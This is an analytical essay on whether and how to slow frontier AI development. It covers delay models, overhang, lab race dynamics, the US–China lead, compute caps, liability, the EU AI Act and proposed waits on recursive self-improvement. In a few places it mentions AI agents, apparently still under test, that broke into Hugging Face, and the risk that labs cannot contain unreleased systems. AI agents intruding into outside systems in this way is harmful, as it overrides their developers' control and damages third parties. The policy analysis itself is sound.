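As in Jones's model, waiting does less harm if medicine improves before launch. If narrow models halved today's death rate, Bostrom's formula would lengthen the best delay in the first case from 8 months to about 6.6 years. Bostrom also considers a scenario in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in 10. He accepts that specialised AI might produce such a breakthrough, but he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

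Bostrom also separates waiting to build AGI from pausing between building and launching it. He expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the actual system, so he favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years. This plan also requires laboratories to contain a system they have built but not released, which they may fail to do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test.

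### Whose future counts

Bostrom's calculations cover only people already alive, and he says they do not by themselves support any particular policy. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that because extinction is permanent, developers should first reduce the risk to a negligible level, for example below 0.001 per cent per century. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

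However, delay could also harm future generations, because some other catastrophe might end humanity first. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if not. If the other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and nothing else matters, a year of waiting loses a thousandth of *L*. Starting from a 10 per cent risk, the worked example then gives a delay of 15 years for *k* = 5 and 32 years for *k* = 20, with remaining risks at launch of 0.5 and 2 per cent respectively. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) similarly finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Narrow models that helped prevent pandemics would lower the other risks and justify a longer wait.

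Caring more about the future does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because every future generation would live longer. That result assumes that only general AI could extend lives this much.

People alive today also have different interests. Someone with a fatal illness may gain from an early launch that would be a bad gamble for a healthy child. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier date, and Jones notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on higher incomes. Advocates of narrow AI could respond by aiming narrow models at the illnesses and shortages that make waiting so harmful for these people.

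### The overhang objection

All of these calculations assume that a delay does not itself make AI more dangerous. Critics of a pause argue that it could, by creating an overhang. Chips and training methods would continue to improve while a rule held back the largest models, so laboratories could make a sudden jump when the rule ended. People would then have less time to learn from each new model. *AI pause will likely backfire* also argues that alignment research would stagnate during the pause.

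An example with invented numbers shows how large the jump might be. Suppose the effective computing power behind the largest models normally grows eightfold every year, through better chips, bigger budgets and better methods. During a six-year stop, budgets stay the same, but chips double in power per dollar every two years and methods double in efficiency every year. By the end, the same budget buys 8 × 64 = 512 times as much effective computing power, equal to three years of normal growth. If laboratories used it all at once, they would quickly make up half of the lost time. If work on methods had stopped too, the jump would equal only one year of normal growth.

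*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would slow chip production, because chip makers plan for the demand they expect, and that fewer researchers might enter the field, so shortages would remain after the pause. A commenter on the essay estimates that a billion dollars would still buy 64 times as much computing power after three years, a fourfold gain every year. The commenter bases this on a graphics chip four times better than its predecessor, but the two chips came out about two years apart, which implies an eightfold gain over three years. The commenter argues more convincingly that a pause would probably limit only the largest training runs, leaving researchers free to improve their methods on smaller models.

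Little historical evidence supports the objection that progress would jump ahead after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies where this had happened and found no clear case. A discussion of the same study mentions land speed records as a partial example, though the faster progress did not last. But AI may be different. A reader of AI Impacts argues that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas progress in AI may depend mostly on computing power, which other industries would keep making cheaper.

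The size of the jump also depends on how the stop ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether labs would return to their old rate of progress or catch up to where they would have been without the stop. Raising the permitted size of models in steps would prevent the fastest catch-up but would prolong the delay.

An overhang can make an otherwise worthwhile delay harmful, but a delay with a good portfolio of narrow models can withstand a larger increase in risk. In the worked example with *k* = 5, the best delay without narrow models is 3.5 years, which reduces the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If the jump afterwards raised the remaining risk by about a third, the delay would no longer be worthwhile. With a portfolio that supplied half the benefits, the risk after 6.9 years would be 2.5 per cent, and the jump would have to multiply it by 2.6 to cancel the gain.

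## What happens if some developers stop and others do not?

Several companies in at least two countries are building general models, whereas the calculations of how long to wait assume that one decision-maker sets the date. A lab that keeps to narrow models may lose its lead to a less careful one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The pressure on each lab depends on what it would lose by stopping and how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

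### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between continuing towards general AI and staying narrow. The figures are invented, in arbitrary units. A lab that continues alone gains 10, and the one that falls behind gains nothing. If both continue, competition reduces the gain to 6 each. If both stay narrow, they gain 5 each. A disaster costs each lab 100, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is *p* if one lab continues and 2*p* if both do. A lab can then expect:

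| | If the other lab continues | If the other lab stays narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6 − 200*p* | 10 − 100*p* |
| Stay narrow | −100*p* | 5 |

Continuing is better as long as *p* is below 6 per cent if the other lab continues, or below 5 per cent if it stays narrow.

At 1 per cent, a lab does better by continuing whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of −1, or 9 instead of 5. So both continue and get 4 each, although both would get 5 if they stopped. A promise to stop would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. They need somebody to enforce the agreement. (Below 0.5 per cent, both labs prefer the race anyway.)

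Between 5 and 6 per cent, each lab does best by matching the other. At 5.5 per cent, for example, a lab should continue only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to continue. Two labs that trusted each other to stop could therefore do so without any penalties, but two equally worried labs without that trust would race. Above 6 per cent, each lab should stop even if the other continues. At 8 per cent, a lab that stops while its rival continues can expect a payoff of −8, compared with −10 if it continues too.

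How hard it is to reach agreement can therefore depend on what the labs believe about risk. If evidence convinced both labs that *p* was 8 per cent, both would stop racing without a treaty. If it convinced only one, that lab would stop and the other would carry on.

If better narrow models made staying narrow worth 8 to each lab instead of 5, a lab would want to break an agreement only when *p* was below 2 per cent. A good portfolio of narrow models therefore makes agreements easier to keep, as well as reducing what labs give up by delaying. Fear of the rival makes restraint harder. If a lab, or the government behind it, thinks that falling behind would mean a loss of 20, it should keep racing against an active rival at any risk below 26 per cent. The example also leaves out losses to everyone else, and labs that count only their own losses will accept risks that the public would refuse.

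### More teams, more hostility and more information

In the two-lab example, a lab either continues or stops. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between *n* teams that each choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

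A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that raises its safety slightly benefits from this in the races it wins, which are one in *n*. But each unit of extra safety lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs it *e* × *s*. The gain and the loss balance when 1/*n* = *es*/μ, which gives

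*s* = μ / (*ne*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c* / (*ne* − *e* + 1). If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its capability lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it prefers this to losing whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. To keep the second team from trying, the leader must set its own safety level no higher than Δ/*e*.

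Applying these rules with μ = 1 gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous in every column. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information also makes it more dangerous. A team with no information has no reason to take extra risks, but a team that knows it is behind may gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind may cut corners. In the table, however, when hostility is moderate, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that is comfortably ahead can see that it is.

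In the model, the risk falls as skill becomes more important relative to cutting corners, a ratio represented by μ. Doubling μ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk for two bitter rivals with full information from 67 to 42 per cent.

The percentages are not forecasts for real laboratories. The model has a single finish line, while AI companies overtake one another every few months and several can prosper at once. Its teams also cannot make agreements. But the rule for the leader, Δ/*e*, is still useful, because under it a lab can be only as careful as its lead allows. Amodei makes the same argument about countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

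### The case for staying at the frontier

If rivals will continue anyway, a careful lab that stops may only make it more likely that a less careful one wins. Amodei argues that a careful lab can also change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its reports on risk help the public judge the industry. It can also influence rivals by competing for staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages.

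He also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a pause in the United States would therefore be undesirable even if somebody could arrange one.

Anthropic's history offers some support for the view that one lab's restraint doesn't stop a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. Amodei thinks the delay hurt the company commercially. Even so, Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Scripps News put its value soon afterwards at around $1.3 trillion. That is far more than the zero in the two-lab example, even though Anthropic fell behind for a while.

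The evidence that rivals copy good practice is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By 16 November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo, is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but finds their access falls short of what Altman promised.

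Older examples are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's earlier one. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents even without Anthropic's example.

### The case that this feeds the race

Amodei concedes that a lab does more to raise its rivals' safety standards if it is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is a bad one. He argues that rivals can imitate a lab's race towards superintelligence as well as its safety standards, and that the example is worth the extra speed only if those standards are high enough, which he doubts. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still set an example. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence.

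*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as it did a year earlier. That is awkward for a company that wants everyone to slow down, though a rival developing AI at the same speed without publishing its risks might be worse.

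Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* disputes the argument about authoritarian states by criticising a strategy that Amodei set out in an earlier essay. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use the resulting military superiority and a share of the benefits to win over other countries. Tegmark replies that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

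Tegmark believes that *p* in the two-lab example is far above 6 per cent. He therefore thinks the United States and China each have reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI on their own territory whatever the other does, just as countries set drug standards for their own sake. His remedy starts with these national bans rather than a treaty. Once both countries had adopted them, they would have a shared interest in pressing everybody else to follow.

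Tegmark's argument fails if Washington or Beijing puts the risk at 2 per cent, or fears the other side's victory nearly as much as a disaster. One reader of his essay suggests that the real disagreement is over whether to fear a permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI, and that only people who do will want to race. Better alignment research could also make a race more attractive, by lowering the risk from a level at which both sides would stop to one at which both would continue.

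Rivals may not be Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both reasons would also count against a pause by every lab in the world. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, an agreement with China would remove only one of his objections.

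### What the pauses of 2026 cost

There was a small test of this in late 2026, when two of the leading labs held back some of their work while a third kept releasing models. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks, including a six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run, led to "costly delays". *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost with commentary on the news site Freedom Bunker, adds that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

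There are reasons to think Anthropic lost little by delaying its training run. It kept its smaller research projects going, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this will make up for part of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy. It also notes that no outsider saw the original date for the training run, so no one can check how far it moved. The post accepts that the date did move, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents it filed for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

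Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since Tech Trenches points out that a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that a six-week delay ruins a lab.

An earlier delay may have set its developer back further. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, a lab with a lead of a few months can delay one model this long and stay ahead, but it can't do so with every model.

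OpenAI's September pause, which the company says came at a real competitive cost, did not keep it out of the market for long. By the time Amodei published his second essay, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was calling OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Neither company has given outsiders enough information to calculate what it lost. A count of departed customers would be more convincing than either company's description of its losses.

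Google kept releasing models while its rivals paused. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's call to slow down, but that did not delay these releases. Four models released in five weeks must have been in preparation long before, so they are not evidence that Google sped up because its rivals had paused.

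The two-lab example suggests that this happens partly because a company cannot match a rival's caution unless it can see it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It responded by publishing improvements in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

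*Racing to the Precipice* implies that such openness could be dangerous, because a lab that learns it is narrowly behind may cut corners to catch up. But the paper's model covers only information about capability. Information about safety could have the opposite effect, because if two labs are each willing to stop provided the other does, each needs a way to confirm that the other has stopped. OpenAI has published information about capability, the riskier kind, in the hope of getting agreement on information about safety.

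### How far behind China is

American labs might reach an agreement among themselves and still worry about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, so the article suggests adding roughly two months to the gap.

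Chinese labs owe part of their position to following American labs closely. They can distil American models by training their own on those models' answers. They can also buy training data a few months later at a much lower price, or copy techniques that others have already tested. ChinaTalk cites calculations by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead.

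These figures allow a rough estimate of how restraint would affect the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months. If American labs gave up half of their computing power for training, they would lose about three months of their seven-month lead. The estimate assumes that the past relationship holds and that China gets no more chips than before.

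If American labs instead kept building models but released each one six months later, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But the strongest models would still exist inside the labs, which limits how much the delay would improve safety. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

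If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could still learn from the existing American models until they caught up. After that, they would have to make their own advances with a sixteenth of the computing power, and their progress would probably slow. Nobody knows by how much, so the United States could well lose its lead during a stop of several years. American labs are also trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways round this. Distillers can still see the code that a model writes and the actions it takes, and Chinese labs seem to have copied most in programming.

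The worry about China is a weaker objection to a pause by one company than to a pause by all. Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of the seven-month American lead. But that lead depends on the best American model, and Google kept working during the delay, so Anthropic lost some ground while the United States lost little or none.

### Models that anyone can download

A stop by the leading labs would not affect models whose parameters are already public. Nobody can recall these models, and anyone with a copy can train them further. Some have come close to the frontier on particular tasks, as gpt-oss-120b did in programming contests and a small Qwen model did in materials science. But both results required work aimed at one kind of problem, so they are weak evidence of how far such models trail in general. Since many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, the seven-month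 gap is probably a fair first guess at their overall lag.

If that guess is right, keeping a dangerous ability out of a company's own product gives the world about seven months before others can download something similar. That time is useful for fixing security flaws or preparing defences, but it does not replace a lasting limit. The developers of downloadable models also learn from the leading developers, so they would slow down too if the leaders did. A lab that does not publish its own models' parameters can also make a difference without giving up any of its research.

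### What Washington and Beijing have said

Even a generous estimate of the American lead may not persuade anyone to use it to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many of them confuse China's general strength with progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, although people also point to Chinese researchers who go home.

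A developer that plans to get further ahead before slowing down will never slow down if no lead feels large enough. The plan can even increase the danger, because one way to widen the lead is to let AI systems speed up their own development.

The US government has mostly treated China as a rival. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese companies were catching up through unauthorised distillation. By the autumn the two governments were also talking. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes an agreement to hold further talks. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige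 either side to slow down, and neither government has promised to.

How much this matters depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, but even that is longer than Epoch's measure of the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects safety research to need many years. He therefore thinks the United States should pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he thinks American labs should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

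## How would a stop or a pacing rule work?

The kind of pause Lifland proposes needs a rule that other labs and governments can check. Some proposals limit what anyone may build, while others let developers continue as long as they can show that their safeguards are good enough. Either way, regulators have to measure something, and a poor measure could stop a harmless narrow system while letting a dangerous general one through.

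### Caps on computing power

Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it. The training cap would keep models from becoming too powerful, and the running cap would keep them from working too fast. Developers would have to measure and report their computation in a standard way. Governments would enforce the caps by law and through security features in AI chips, similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre thinks officials could check compliance through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make these chips.

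A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can make a second estimate and compare the two.

The computation used to train a model is easier to check than its abilities, but it does not measure how many things the model can do. A cap that allowed GPT-4 would also allow AlphaFold, which needed far less computation. The same cap could block a very large weather model but would allow a small chatbot.

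A fixed cap also loosens with time. If training methods double in efficiency every year, then after five years a lab could stay under the cap and still build a model that would once have needed 32 times as much computation. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to halve the cap every year, so it would restrict more and more small labs. OpenAI had this sort of problem in mind in 2023, when it said that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Aguirre's supply-chain checks would work well for large new data centres, but less well for chips already sold.

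### Liability and licences

Suppose a coding agent deletes a hospital's records. Under ordinary negligence rules, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it only has to show that the agent caused the loss. Aguirre wants strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from this liability. A company could reduce its legal risk by giving up one of those three properties, so the rule would discourage generality without banning it.

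Amodei would keep the existing standard of reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also says obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is necessary but not enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

Strict liability would work less well for the disasters Aguirre most wants to prevent than for ordinary accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1.3 trillion caused a $10 trillion disaster, it could pay for at most 13 per cent of the damage. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand, the expected damage would be $10 billion, but the company's expected payment would be at most $1.3 billion.

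Aguirre would add graded regulation. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building them, while specialised and weaker systems would face lighter oversight. Officials would still have to decide which grade a system belongs in. The airline agent that Hong and colleagues describe would be hard to classify. Relins and Birks would judge it by the general model inside it, but under a safe harbour for controllable systems it might be judged by what the booking software lets it do, which would give companies an easy way to avoid strict liability.

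Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A workable ban would need to specify how broad an AI's abilities must be, as well as how strong, because a chess program already surpasses people at chess.

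### What European law calls general

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Developers must document such models, among other duties. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

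ESM-2, the protein model that Maiwald and colleagues filtered, is a borderline case. Biologists can use it for several purposes, such as predicting the effects of mutations. They might count these as separate tasks, but someone comparing ESM-2 with ChatGPT would probably count them as one task.

The Act's explanatory notes suggest that ESM-2 is general. Under them, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which includes predicting hidden parts of the data. The 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 fits this description. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that ESM-2 is not general. Their rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, none of which ESM-2 produces.

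The guidelines give the more sensible answer, since ESM-2 can't do anything outside biology. But they reach it by listing kinds of output, not by measuring generality. A protein model with extensive knowledge of viruses would also fall outside the definition, so a government would need a separate rule for dangerous specialised models.

The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This is another gap for anyone who wants to control development, and it would leave out the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

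### What the companies have promised

Conditional rules began as company policies. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and pledged to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

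A lab's own policy is a weak limit because the lab can rewrite it, especially when following it would lose the lab money. Anthropic's change also shows how competition between labs can weaken a promise. The company can still choose to stop, but it is no longer obliged to in the situation where stopping would hurt it most.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles. It wanted the leading labs to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches called the proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

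Anthropic's later steps do not depend on its rivals. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

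These are real changes if the company's account is accurate, but they are hard to judge from outside. A count of 18,000 issues does not show how many were serious. Tech Trenches objects that the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by criteria that Anthropic alone sets. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

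### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

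His November essay turned to legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, sets out its five principles:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
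- A more capable new model could not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block a model's training or use if it passed certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

These principles would cover unreleased models, which the European definition leaves out. But they do not distinguish narrow from general systems, and Amodei has not said where the capability limits would be.

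Mowshowitz likes most of the list but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept a separate policy of its own. He adds that the major labs already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

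Embedded evaluators could help with the first problem, since they can see whether a company does what its reports claim. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that evaluators can check training and safeguards "at the level of nuts and bolts". Banking offers a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. But the labs have not yet given evaluators full access, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to trade secrets. Unlike evaluators invited by a lab, a supervisor with legal powers could demand that access.

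### A speed limit on self-improvement

The waiting period is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement, and the successor could do the same. Amodei thinks this full recursive self-improvement may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

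The table shows how long a generation of models would take with different waits, assuming that all progress stops during the wait. This assumption favours the proposal.

| Time per generation without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

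When a generation takes half a year, a 14-day wait adds only 8 per cent to that time. The longer waits matter most if AI greatly speeds up research. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models become. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, and at that pace few people would have time to study each new model properly.

For now, Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations, Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. The 14-day waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when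 the driver needs to stop.

On the same assumption, 90-day waits would add 540 days, or about a year and a half, which is within the year or two that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the danger. But Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone, and Häggström considers this indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that the experiment is a first small step, that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

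Progress would continue during a wait, because older models could still do the work. According to Freedom Bunker, METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI doing AI research. If so, removing all AI help would reduce the pace from twice its old level to about 1.2 times that level. Barring only the newest model would reduce it by much less. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told reporters that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

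The wait also has two loopholes. Anthropic exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for instance, may also make it more useful for building the next one. The legal version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to advance in many small steps, none significant by itself. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all the progress since the last wait.

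### Perplexity as a yardstick

Adding up progress requires a scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and then averages over the whole text:

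log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = *e* raised to the log-perplexity

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4 ≈ 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

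OpenAI has published the scores of its models since GPT-3.5. The perplexities in the table follow from its log-perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
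| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants labs to agree not to pass a certain perplexity score until people are much better at understanding and monitoring AI. He argues that developers cannot predict which abilities will appear, but they can track the progress in pretraining that produces them. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once every model does well on them, whereas perplexity has remained informative for years. Unlike a cap on computation, a perplexity limit would also account for better training methods. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

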